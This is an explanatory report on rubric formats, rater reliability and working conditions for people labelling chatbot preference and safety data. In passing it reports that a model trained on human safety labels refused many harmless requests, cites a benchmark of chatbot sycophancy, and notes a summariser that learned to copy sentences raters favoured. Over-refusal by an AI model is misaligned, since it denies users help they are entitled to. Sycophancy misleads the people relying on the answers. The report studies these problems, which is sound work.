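DeepMind tried to reduce how much raters had to remember when it built its chatbot Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 rules for Sparrow, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Each rule was short and made sense without the others. A rater saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether it had.

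The researchers compared this approach with a single general rule against harmful statements. They collected 1,078 conversations and had two other raters judge each one against every specific rule and the general rule. They combined the judgements on the specific rules into one verdict on whether the conversation broke any of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance much as kappa does, was 0.53 for this verdict and 0.37 for the general rule.

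Narrower questions probably left raters with less to interpret. Raters agreed more, but there was no answer key to show whether they applied the rules as DeepMind intended. Some short rules remained difficult, such as the one against microaggressions (subtle slights against a group), on which agreement was low.

Recording which rule a conversation broke also helped with training. A model that predicted violations of each rule separately scored 0.85 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on the same conversations and labels, but only to predict whether a conversation broke any rule, scored 0.77.

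A list of rules will have gaps. When raters tried to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered. A long list also takes time to apply. To avoid tiring raters, Glaese and colleagues gave each one no more than five rules per conversation, so checking a conversation against all 23 rules takes five raters, or ten to get two opinions on each rule.

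DeepMind still used a holistic choice to judge how helpful Sparrow's answers were. Raters who picked the best of three answers agreed 67% of the time, with an alpha of 0.44. All of them had completed a tutorial with feedback, and the researchers kept data only from those who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. Many of these raters had never worked with Sparrow's rules, and Glaese and colleagues warn that they may have unknowingly chosen answers that broke the rules. A company that divides its criteria among separate tasks has to decide what to do when the labels conflict.

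### Asking about a fact or about a violation

The wording of a question about a rule can change the answer, even when the rule depends only on facts. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in flats and guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in the school meal policy.

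Some Mechanical Turk workers did not see the rule and said only whether each of three features was present in an item. If a worker found any of them, the researchers counted the item as a violation. Other workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. Each of the four collections had 2,000 items, with 20 workers per item in each group.

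The factual questions produced more violations in all four collections. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. On 37.8% of the meals, the two groups differed by more than chance would readily explain. Telling the raters who answered factual questions what the judgments were for, such as whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", didn't remove the difference.

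People may be more reluctant to accuse someone of breaking a rule than to report a fact. The way the researchers combined the answers could also explain part of the gap. If a worker wrongly reports each absent feature 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, combining three questions gives a false violation 14% of the time. But workers who answered the factual questions also reported 11 of the 12 features more often than workers who judged violations. That comparison is also imperfect, because someone who has just decided that a meal is acceptable has little reason to list its faults.

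Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct verdicts as the right target for a system that judges violations. For preference labelling, the right question depends on the guidelines. A rater who knows that response B contains a false claim might still say it follows the accuracy rule because the error seems harmless. If the guidelines' author wants every repeatable falsehood to count, the form should ask whether the response contains one. But if the author wants raters to excuse trivial cases, asking only about facts would make the labels too strict.

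### Marking errors in the text

Researchers in machine translation have the most experience with error marking. In their standard method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts mark each error, classify it by type and rate its severity. In a cheaper method, bilingual raters give one score from 0 to 100. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested a compromise in which raters mark each error as major or minor, without classifying it by type, and then give an overall score with the marks still visible.

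The study compared the methods on English-to-German translations from 12 systems and one human translator, using the ranking from an earlier MQM project with highly regarded raters as the standard. The study's own MQM raters and the raters who used the compromise each ordered about 95% of the 78 possible pairs the same way as the standard. Raters who gave only overall scores did noticeably worse. They placed the human translation in the second group, whereas the earlier MQM raters had put it clearly first.

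The overall scores that raters gave after marking errors produced a better ranking than a formula based on the marks. Raters can allow for things a formula misses, such as one mistake that affects several words or a long passage with more room for errors. The researchers conclude that their compromise was faster and cheaper than MQM, partly because it didn't require specially trained experts.

However, the number of errors depended heavily on who was marking. The earlier MQM raters marked an average of 3.37 errors per passage, while the new MQM raters marked 0.53 in the same passages. The two groups still ranked the systems almost identically. For preference labels, this suggests that the same rater should mark both answers. If a strict rater marked A and a lenient one marked B, the difference in their totals would be a poor measure of which answer was better.

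These rankings also average over about 156 passages per system, whereas a preference label usually depends on one pair of answers. Error marking could therefore work very well for comparing two models and still be unreliable for choosing between two particular answers.

More recent work focuses on checking the marks. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes a second pass in which a rater reviews errors that the same rater, someone else or a program has already marked. Reviewing a program's marks took 12% less time than starting from scratch for Chinese-to-English translation, but only 2% less for English-to-German. The second pass is mainly meant to improve the marks, so a company shouldn't expect it to save much time. The paper also cites a 2025 study that tried to make ratings more consistent by having raters mark errors in two translations side by side, which is closer to preference labelling.

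A major appeal of both error marks and rule questions is that they let readers trace a label to a reason, but raters can agree on a score while recording different reasons. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in chatbots, asked trained raters to score its severity on a four-point scale and cite the rules the chatbot had broken. Two raters' scores were within one point of each other 91.9% of the time, though random scores would be that close 62.5% of the time. The overlap between the rules they cited, measured as the number both cited divided by the number either cited, averaged only 0.229.

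This overlap is a strict measure, since two raters who agree on the main fault score only 0.5 if one of them adds a second. The severity score also determined which rules raters could cite. Pairs who agreed on severity had an overlap of 0.828, so their reasons were fairly consistent, but a single rater's list of broken rules would be a poor basis for an audit.

### Which format to use

None of these studies compared all four formats on the same answers, so choosing a format takes some judgment. Reliability and validity are worth considering separately, because raters can agree on labels that don't measure the intended quality.

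| Format | Reliability | Validity | Cost | Ability to audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic choice | Moderate for one rater, better when pooled | Best for overall quality, but open to shared defaults | Lowest | Shows only which answer won |
| Criterion scoring | Moderate | Depends on whether the criteria separate the answers | More than twice the time of a choice in the legal study | Shows a score for each quality, though halo effects may distort it |
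| One question per rule | Better than one general question about harm | Good for clear rules, poor for faults outside them | Rises with the number of rules | Shows which rule the rater thought an answer broke |
| Error marking | Rankings are steadier than error counts | Good for faults in a particular passage, poor for tone | High, but lower without error categories | Lets a second person check each marked passage |

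A holistic choice suits a company that wants to know which answer people prefer, particularly if it can vary the answers' length and tone to see how much they affect the choice. For a strict prohibition or a factual requirement, a question about that rule is safer, because the rater can't let a pleasant style make up for a violation. Error marking is worth the extra work when a false statement could do real harm and someone will review the marks. Criterion scores are most useful for finding out what a model does badly. Before using their total as a preference label, a company should check that the criteria distinguish answers its own experts consider clearly better from those they consider clearly worse.

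Nadia's rubric mixes these purposes, so one format won't suit all of it. A program can count the words. Another rater, who sees only the factual claims, can mark any that are false and likely to be repeated. If only one answer contains such an error and safety isn't an issue, the priority rule determines which answer is preferred. Nadia would then choose holistically only when the rule doesn't decide between the answers, which is where the company wants her judgment of what would help a nine-year-old.

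## What preference datasets reveal about how raters read their instructions

Researchers who test rubric formats can often compare raters' labels with a standard they set beforehand, but a company with a finished preference dataset usually has only the labels. To try to infer from the labels how raters understood their instructions, researchers have compared raters with the people who wrote those instructions, looked for rules that predict a rater's choices, and checked whether a rater treats similar items alike.

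### What developers noticed in their own data

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write summaries, using 60,000 judgments in which raters picked the best of four. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the original text, skipping irrelevant introductions. Raters thought highly of these summaries, but the researchers suspected that the raters were relying on simple rules of thumb.

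A copied sentence is nearly always faithful to its source, and a rater can check it quickly, whereas checking a paraphrase requires understanding both texts. It is also reasonable to want accuracy in a summary. The labels would have looked the same whether the raters misread the instructions, found them vague or wanted to save effort.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues worked much more closely with their raters. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. They also measured how often raters chose the same summary as the researchers. OpenAI's InstructGPT team and Anthropic's Bai and colleagues published similar figures in 2022. The last column below corrects for chance, assuming that each answer wins half the time:

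| Project | Who was compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Raters with researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened contractors with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened contractors with one another | 77% | 0.54 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% | 0.26 |

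In the 2020 project, raters agreed with the researchers at least as often as the researchers agreed with one another, so a misunderstanding that affected only the raters is unlikely. The researchers disagreed with one another on about a quarter of the pairs.

Anthropic's 63% looks much worse, but Bai and colleagues let workers decide what "helpful" meant. Even if workers had been given a standard, 63% agreement could mean either that they often failed to apply it or that many pairs were too close to call. If workers applied the researchers' standard to 26% of pairs and guessed on the rest, they would agree with the researchers on 26% of pairs plus half of the other 74%, or 63%. Agreement would also be 63% if every worker understood the standard perfectly but 74% of pairs were so close that workers and researchers alike had to guess. A company could distinguish these cases by having two researchers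 label the same pairs. They would nearly always agree in the first case, but only 63% of the time in the second.

Agreement rates also miss any error that raters share. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which raters ranked replies to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some raters favoured replies that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions.

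Mu and colleagues use the case to illustrate how raters can fall back on personal biases when instructions are not specific enough. On that account, the instructions did not cover users abroad, so the raters had no such rule to misread. The gap was easy to leave because the replies OpenAI wanted included an apology that acknowledged the user's emotional state, and a rater could check carefully for that without wondering where the user lived. Mu and colleagues add that correcting such a problem often means relabelling the data or collecting more, which is slow and expensive.

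### Fitting rules to each rater

Asking raters to explain every label would also be expensive, and people often give inaccurate accounts of their own decisions. Oesterling and colleagues therefore tried to work out each rater's reasons from the labels. Their method has four steps:

1. List things a conversation might contain that could matter to safety, such as a mention of a weapon or a user asking for advice.
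2. Have a language model record which of these each conversation contains. The entries should be facts, not judgments, so the model notes that someone mentions a weapon but not whether the mention is harmful.
3. Search for combinations of entries that predict which conversations a particular rater marked unsafe.
4. Do the same for labels from safety experts, and see which of the rater's rules are missing from the experts' set.

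The fitted rules have a simple form:

unsafe if (A and B) or (C and D) or …

Here each letter stands for something present in the conversation. If no rule applies, the model predicts "safe". Oesterling and colleagues chose this design because people call a reply unsafe for what it contains, but don't call it safe for mentioning a harmless topic such as food.

Suppose the experts' labels fit the rule "the user insults a group and the chatbot agrees". One rater's labels fit that rule but also fit a second, "the user insults a group and the chatbot changes the subject", which shows where this rater departs from the experts. Another rater's labels fit the rule "the user insults a group", which doesn't mention the chatbot, so this rater seems to be judging the user.

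Oesterling and colleagues took their 350 conversations from DICES, a public dataset in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. All 123 raters labelled every conversation. They were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, so a polite refusal of a hateful request should count as safe. The researchers found three patterns in which some raters departed from the experts:

| What made raters mark a reply unsafe | The researchers' explanation | Another possible explanation |
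|---|---|---|
| The user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely | The rater misread the task | The rater thought any reply short of an objection was unsafe |
| The chatbot changed the subject | The policy didn't say whether this was enough | The rater held a stricter view of harm |
| The chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic | The policy didn't cover this case | The rater expected the question to encourage the user |

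The first pattern is the best evidence of misreading in any of these datasets, because the instructions did specify what to judge. The researchers give an example of each pattern, which shows that it occurs but not how common it is.

The follow-up questions illustrate a gap in a policy. The chatbot in DICES is often friendly and non-committal, and tends to express confusion or ask what the user means. That would be a sensible reply to an unclear request, but it also invites a user who has just said something hateful to continue. The experts marked the example safe, but a rater who disagreed had not necessarily overlooked anything in the policy.

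### What the fitted rules can't separate

A rule can predict a rater's labels without being her reason for them. For example, a chatbot may give worse replies to users who say offensive things. If the list of concepts doesn't include what was wrong with those replies, the program may produce a rule about the user instead. A rater who judged only the replies will then appear to have misread the task.

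Each rater also provides little data. A rater who marks 20% of the DICES conversations unsafe gives 70 examples of what she objects to. Even 100 concepts can form 4,950 pairs, so quite different rules may fit those examples equally well.

Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on labels produced by five language models. The rules in "or" form correctly predicted 71% to 83% of labels that the program had not been given. They did less well on the unsafe labels, which matter most here, identifying 47% to 78% of the items a model had marked unsafe. Overall accuracy can overstate how well a rule works, since predicting "safe" for every item would be 80% accurate for a labeller who marked 20% of items unsafe.

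In a test with a known answer, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted rules recovered the difference. This is encouraging, but the difference was large, and both judges followed their instructions consistently. A rater who forgets the instructions halfway through a shift would be much harder to detect.

Group comparisons raise a further problem. The researchers fitted rules to the majority labels of different demographic groups and interpreted differences between the rules as differences in values. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot later praised the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. A rule covering this reply appeared for millennials but not for older raters, who were more likely to accept the reply.

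Another rule appeared for raters with a college education but not for those with less schooling. It combined false claims, manipulative misinformation, a user discussing a possible action and a chatbot refusing to comply. It picked out a conversation in which the chatbot seemed to recommend tea for a cough. The researcher inferred from reading the conversation that these raters may have objected to medical advice from a chatbot, but none of the rule's conditions concerns medicine.

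If one group misreads the task more often than another, the resulting difference in their labels will look like a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that a company doesn't overlook what those groups consider harmful. The aim is reasonable, but a company that added these rules automatically could adopt some that came from misreading the task.

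The researchers acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about, "but not why". A company could look for the reason with a small experiment. If the fitted rules suggest that a rater is judging the user, the company could show her the same reply after a politer user message that leaves the reply just as appropriate. If her label changes, she was probably judging the user. For the chatbot that changed the subject, the company could ask the rater whether its policy allows the reply and whether she would allow it herself. A rater who answers yes and then no understands the policy but disagrees with it.

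### Raters who contradict themselves

A company can also look for raters whose labels don't fit any consistent rule. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people on Prolific rated the same 150 requests from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which the same person scored identical replies to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the cases by hand and attributed 25 to non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no real opinion, and only four to confusion about the task or inattention. In one of these four, a chatbot had repeated the user's question word for word, and the same person scored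 the reply 47 one time and 1 another.

The researchers started from contradictory scores, so their sample excluded anyone who misunderstood the task consistently. Four out of 44 is therefore not an estimate of how often raters are confused. The researchers also inferred the cause from the type of content, reasoning that nobody has stable preferences about greetings, but a careless click would look the same in the scores.

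No rater in PluriHarms scored the same request twice, so the researchers compared requests they considered equivalent. One asked for steps to override a reactor's boron control systems "ignoring alarms". The other asked for a plan to maximise the reactor's power output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0. The two scores differed by more than 30 points for 24.2% of raters, and the second request averaged 15 points lower. Raters who know little about reactors may have judged each request by how alarming it sounded, which would reflect a lack of technical knowledge more than a misunderstanding of the instructions.

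Some of the pairs may not have been equivalent. In one pair, both users wanted to know how to take an app apart to find its weaknesses, but only one added "without exploiting them". Elsewhere in the same analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated wish to avoid harm as a reason for a lower score, so a rater who scored the two requests differently could have been applying the same principle.

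### Removing the inconsistent raters

The paper's headline figures, changed majority verdicts on 18.6% of requests and a shift of over 13 points in average ratings, come from a filter that used neither repeated nor reworded requests. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five requests, they then calculated

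inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance in random groups of the same rater's scores).

A value well below 1 means that the rater gave similar scores to requests on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stable preferences, and a value near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

That reading is questionable for this dataset. Li and colleagues generated the requests by rewriting each original at 11 levels of harm, then chose a varied set with many borderline cases. Requests on one theme can therefore differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose two raters each score five requests about self-harm and five about banking, and both put the five requests in each theme in the same order:

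| Rater | Self-harm | Banking | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each request | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 1.1 |
| Judges mostly by topic | 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0.03 |

The second rater does better on this measure, although the first may have read the requests more carefully. A rater who gives a high score to every request about self-harm will look very consistent, even if one request comes from a teacher who wants to help a pupil.

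The published 13-point figure is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

For each of 150 requests, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and recorded the verdict as whether most of them scored the request above 50. Compared with draws from all the raters, 17 verdicts (11.3%) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 (7.3%) changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. Only the combined total of 28 comes close to the published 18.6%. Unless the calculation left out some requests, removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts.

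That is still a substantial effect, but it isn't good evidence of confusion. Li and colleagues showed raters one example for each end of the scale, a question about the weather in Seattle and one about trafficking children. They told raters to place everything else between the two according to their own values and judgment, so there was no detailed rubric to misunderstand. Some raters may have scored the topic when they should have scored the request, but the filter would tend to keep those raters.

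Weak opinions may explain some of the contradictory scores in PRISM, since a person with no view about a request might give it any score. They explain the effect of the filter less well. The less consistent raters in PluriHarms tended to give lower harm scores (the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65), so one effect of the filter was to select stricter raters.

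This kind of selection could explain the changed verdicts by itself. About 64% of the requests came from the middle three of the 11 levels of harm, where many majorities are probably narrow, and replacing lenient raters with strict ones would reverse some of them. Filtering the same raters by strictness alone, and separately at random, would show how much the inconsistency measure adds. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would lead to better reward models. They also found that a rater's age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, so a company couldn't screen for it with a questionnaire.

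### The defaults that raters fall back on

Labels are better evidence of what raters responded to than of why they did so. Length is the default that comes up most often, and a new example comes from Psychias and Gao (2026), in *AD4EDU*, who asked blind and low-vision people to compare spoken descriptions of lecture slides. The table sets out the defaults documented so far, and whether the instructions had ruled them out:

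| Default | Evidence | Did the instructions rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Yang and colleagues' lawyers and Psychias and Gao's raters tended to choose longer texts | No |
| Confident tone | Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers | Yes, the question was about errors |
| Dislike of refusals | The same crowdworkers marked down refusals of reasonable requests more than factual errors | No, they gave an overall score |
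| Familiarity | Some OpenAI raters favoured a US hotline number | Apparently not |
| Ease of checking | OpenAI's raters in 2019 liked summaries made of copied sentences | Unclear |
| The user's behaviour | Some DICES raters marked safe replies unsafe after a harmful message | Yes |

Familiarity is the most speculative entry. A rater in the United States would recognise the hotline as real and useful, but a rater anywhere might have thought any phone number was better than none.

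The evidence on refusals is mixed. Crowdworkers disliked them when the request was reasonable, but some DICES raters wanted an explicit refusal where the chatbot had changed the subject. Mu and colleagues also report that human safety labels can make a model too cautious. A model trained with these labels refused too many harmless requests and scored 91.7 on an F1 measure combining safety and usefulness, compared with 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful. This is indirect evidence about raters, since the choice of training prompts can also make a model cautious. Raters may well prefer refusals when a request looks dangerous and dislike them otherwise. If so, errors would be most likely on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

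Psychias and Gao compared raters' choices about length with an explicit standard. They compiled 45 rules for audio description, which is narration that tells blind students what is on the screen. One rule sets a default limit of 25 words, because a description must fit into the lecturer's pauses. Half of the available pauses in their recordings lasted no more than about half a second. Four volunteers compared 400 pairs of descriptions, including 34 pairs written to differ only in length. A language model scored the same descriptions against the standard. Leaving out ties, the raters agreed with the model's length scores in only 16 of 97 judgments (16.5%). In the other 81, they preferred the longer description, which the standard penalises.

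The instructions in the rating tool contained none of the 45 rules, so the raters' choices don't show that they ignored the word limit. Raters had to pick the description that would serve a blind student better, and the instructions included the line "There is no right answer being scored". The raters also heard each description by itself, so a long one never drowned out the lecturer. Under those conditions, it was sensible for them to prefer more information, and they were people the descriptions were meant to serve. To find out whether they could apply the limit, the researchers would have to explain it and play the descriptions during the lecture.

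Labels that match a standard don't necessarily show that raters were following it. Another rule says that a description should name the thing the lecturer is pointing at, instead of saying that the cursor is pointing at something. The raters hadn't been shown this rule either, but on pairs in the same data that differed in this respect, their choices agreed with the language model's scores 89.1% of the time.

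## Reports from working raters and from internal documents

The labels in a dataset can suggest that a rater judged the user instead of the chatbot, but finding out why usually requires asking the rater. Journalists, a trade union and a few researchers have asked raters about their instructions, and some have obtained copies of the instructions. The raters' accounts often don't distinguish between different problems. A rater who calls her guidelines hopeless may mean that they are unclear, that they keep changing, that she has no time to read them, or that she has no reason to care about them.

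Nadia might miss the definition of a major error because it is badly worded, because her company rewrote it last Tuesday after she had learned the old one, because she has only three minutes for each pair, or because she has stopped caring which answer wins. Rewriting page 31 would help if the wording is the problem. If the definition has just changed, a rewrite would give her yet another version to learn, and if she is short of time or has stopped caring, it would make no difference.

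### Who spoke

The broadest source is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the campaign group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July that year and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, the companies that supply raters to AI developers. Some rated search results or chatbots' answers, while others wrote content or checked it for safety.

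The survey can't show how common any problem is among raters in general, because the respondents chose to take part. A union's appeal probably attracts more people with complaints than without. But the survey may also have missed some of the worst-affected workers because they feared breaking a non-disclosure agreement or had already quit.

The researchers and journalists who collected the accounts below did not compare what raters said with the labels those raters produced. The accounts can therefore suggest why labels might be wrong, but not how many were wrong.

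### Instructions that don't cover the work

A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that training was almost non-existent. Raters still had to reach 97% accuracy, working from Google Docs that didn't cover the range of AI answers they saw each day. A Telus worker said his training covered only ordinary tasks, but several times a week he received tasks he hadn't been trained for.

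The 97% target is hard to assess without knowing how GlobalLogic decided which ratings were correct. If it checked close comparisons against another rater's opinion, the target would be unrealistic even for someone who understood the guidelines perfectly, since OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A rater with such a target has good reason to guess what the reviewer wants instead of applying the rubric.

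Only 14% of the survey's respondents said the measures for staying in good standing at their job were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. These figures concern how employers judge workers rather than rubrics, but the two problems can overlap. A former worker on Outlier, a platform for AI training work, said that projects were subjective but the people running them liked to call them objective. Someone without this worker's expertise in business had marked down one of their answers. Managers sometimes advised workers to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of handling an appeal properly. A rater who never gets an explanation can't tell whether they or the reviewer misread the rubric.

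An AI fact-checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all poor or unusable work. It's unclear how they could have known about work beyond their own projects.

Internal documents provide some check on these complaints. According to OSnews, Bloomberg interviewed six contract workers who assessed AI answers for Google in 2023 and saw some of their instructions, which it called "convoluted". Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that these workers were at Appen and Accenture and reviewed answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. "Convoluted" could mean tangled sentences or many interacting rules, and these problems would need different remedies.

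*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media, describes leaked guides and Slack channels from an OpenAI project and quotes someone who works with the prompts. Contractors read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several answers. One guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which leaves contractors to decide how much warmth is appropriate.

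A reviewer can use the written summary to see whether the contractor misunderstood the prompt, but not how the contractor understood the rubric. Contractors may also have to work out what a user meant after a program has removed personal details. OpenAI told Cox that it filters conversations before contractors see them, and OpenAI acknowledges on its website that the filter sometimes removes too much or too little.

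Researchers have also examined instructions that anyone can look up. For Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021), in *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs*, Huynh registered as a new worker on Mechanical Turk and looked at the language and speech tasks available at noon each day for a week in August 2021. She could inspect 56 different tasks and found problems with the instructions in 15 of them, or 27%:

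- Twelve were incomplete, usually because they explained only some of the categories that workers had to use.
- Two had instructions that didn't help with the actual task.
- One was ambiguous.

She classed none as completely unclear. The same team's later paper, *DialCrowd 2.0* (Huynh, Chiang and colleagues, 2022), gives the total as 28%, apparently because it adds rounded percentages. Seven of the 56 tasks wouldn't open, so the share among tasks with readable instructions was probably nearer 31%.

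One person made these judgments, and she couldn't access another 46 tasks because she was new. The requesters for those tasks relied more on qualification tests and workers they already knew, so they may also have written their instructions more carefully. The result looks worse than the favourable ratings Wu and Quinn's workers gave posted tasks, but those workers hadn't tried the tasks.

Huynh and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that people given ambiguous instructions rely on their experience of similar tasks. An experienced rater may therefore unknowingly fill a gap in the guidelines with a rule from a previous employer.

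### Instructions that keep changing

One Project Lily contractor in North America told 404 Media that the guidelines changed often and sometimes made demands that were hard to reconcile, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT* ("Hundreds of people hired to rate conversations on ChatGPT"). This contractor earned more than $50 an hour, over three times the median wage in the union's survey, so the complaint isn't confined to badly paid work. The Florida fact-checker said three or four revisions in quick succession wasted hundreds of hours of workers' time. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which summarises the Guardian's 2025 interviews with Google's contract raters, also mentions "rapidly changing guidelines" and tight deadlines.

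Guidelines may change often because they are being improved. OpenAI revised its InstructGPT instructions because raters had found problems, and Pradhan and colleagues improved accuracy by adding rulings on unclear cases. But even a good revision creates work for raters, who have to read it, find what has changed and stop using the old rule.

Paying raters to read revisions needn't cost much. If a company issues two revisions a week and each takes 20 minutes to read, a rater with the survey's median hours (29 a week) and median pay ($15 an hour) would spend about 2% of her time reading them, which would cost the company $10 a week. If the company doesn't pay for that time, she has an obvious reason to skip the reading.

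Changing the task is more disruptive than changing a rule. One GlobalLogic worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she had become skilled at judging AI answers for accuracy, tone, grammar and relevance. Then her tasks changed without warning, and she now does something completely different each day. Someone in her position may have little chance to learn any set of rules well enough to apply it easily.

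Companies could measure the effect of revisions from their own records. If they know when a rule changed, they can look at pairs on which the old and new versions favour different answers. Raters who keep choosing the answer the old version favours have probably missed the revision or not learned it.

### Minutes per task

In the union's survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of them said it was often too short to complete the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them to someone else at least occasionally because of the time limit, and 33% did so every week.

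Going over the time limit can also cost raters money. A Telus worker said he might have five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. If he took ten minutes, he would be paid for only five, which would cut a $15 hourly wage to $7.50. The former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. On some projects, a task expired after an hour and the worker received nothing.

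Bloomberg interviewed raters whose deadlines could be as short as three minutes. Reading two 300-word answers at 250 words a minute takes 2.4 minutes, which would leave 36 seconds to read the prompt, check any facts, consult the guidelines and enter a rating. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment took a median of 4.73 minutes to score one document with a rubric.

Under such a time limit, a rater may know where to find a definition but decide not to look. Her label will be the same as if she had misunderstood it. Unclear text also takes longer to apply, so raters may blame the time limit when the wording is at fault. To separate these causes, a company could give randomly chosen raters more paid time with the same guidelines. If they made fewer mistakes on test items than the other raters, lack of time was part of the problem. Any remaining mistakes would suggest problems with the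 text, the training or the raters' motivation.

Skipping could also affect who labels the most demanding items. If careful raters skip long answers because they can't judge them properly in the time allowed, more of the labels on long answers will come from raters who are willing to hurry.

Raters also need time to learn the guidelines. In the survey, 26% of respondents said they received no pay for training. The share was 56% among independent contractors and 10% among full-time employees. More than half (53%) said they received no pay for time spent on qualification tests. A WeLocalize rater in Ohio said that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it so that they don't have to pay for it. Among respondents, 15% called the training they received highly effective, 49% moderately effective and 36% not effective.

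AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks for which they aren't adequately trained. This figure seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never". The detailed answers add up to 83%, with 46% of respondents saying it happened several times a week or more and 37% saying it happened only "sometimes", meaning at least once a month.

### Questions beyond a rater's knowledge

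A rater who understands the guidelines and has plenty of time may still not know enough about the subject to apply them. The workers Bloomberg interviewed judged answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise in them.

For a time, the guidelines for Gemini, Bard's successor, let raters hired through GlobalLogic skip prompts that required expertise they didn't have, such as coding or mathematics. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported, from internal guidance it had seen, that this had changed. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google told GlobalLogic not to let raters skip prompts outside their expertise. Raters had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if a lot of information was missing, or if the content was harmful and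 required special consent forms. Android Authority quotes the old and new wording.

One contractor objected that the change could reduce accuracy, because skipping had let someone better qualified take the task. Google replied, according to Engadget, that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. If so, a mistaken rating wouldn't train Gemini directly, but it could still mislead Google about how well Gemini answers specialist questions, if Google uses the ratings to measure that.

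The new rule is clear, but following it may still produce poor labels. A rater with no medical training can tell whether an answer about heart drugs is polite and well organised. If the form asks for one overall rating, hers will depend mainly on politeness and organisation, as it would if she had ignored the accuracy criterion. Separate scores for each criterion would avoid some of this, provided she could leave accuracy blank. The notes help only if Google uses them to discount the ratings or to send the answers to an expert.

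The old rule could also fail, because it relied on raters to recognise when they didn't know enough about a subject, and people often misjudge their own understanding.

### Raters with no reason to care

One GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian, in a remark that Futurism quotes, "We had no idea where it was going, how it was being used". Raters who don't know the purpose of their work lose a source of motivation, and they lack information that could help them with cases the guidelines don't mention.

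For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed crowdworkers through a paid task on Mechanical Turk. They received 207 responses in a week and discarded 59 as spam or incomplete. When asked what would help with confusing questions, such as those that call for subjective ratings, 69.1% of workers chose the purpose of the question and 50.0% chose more context. One worker complained that requesters often provide only "super basic, obvious examples".

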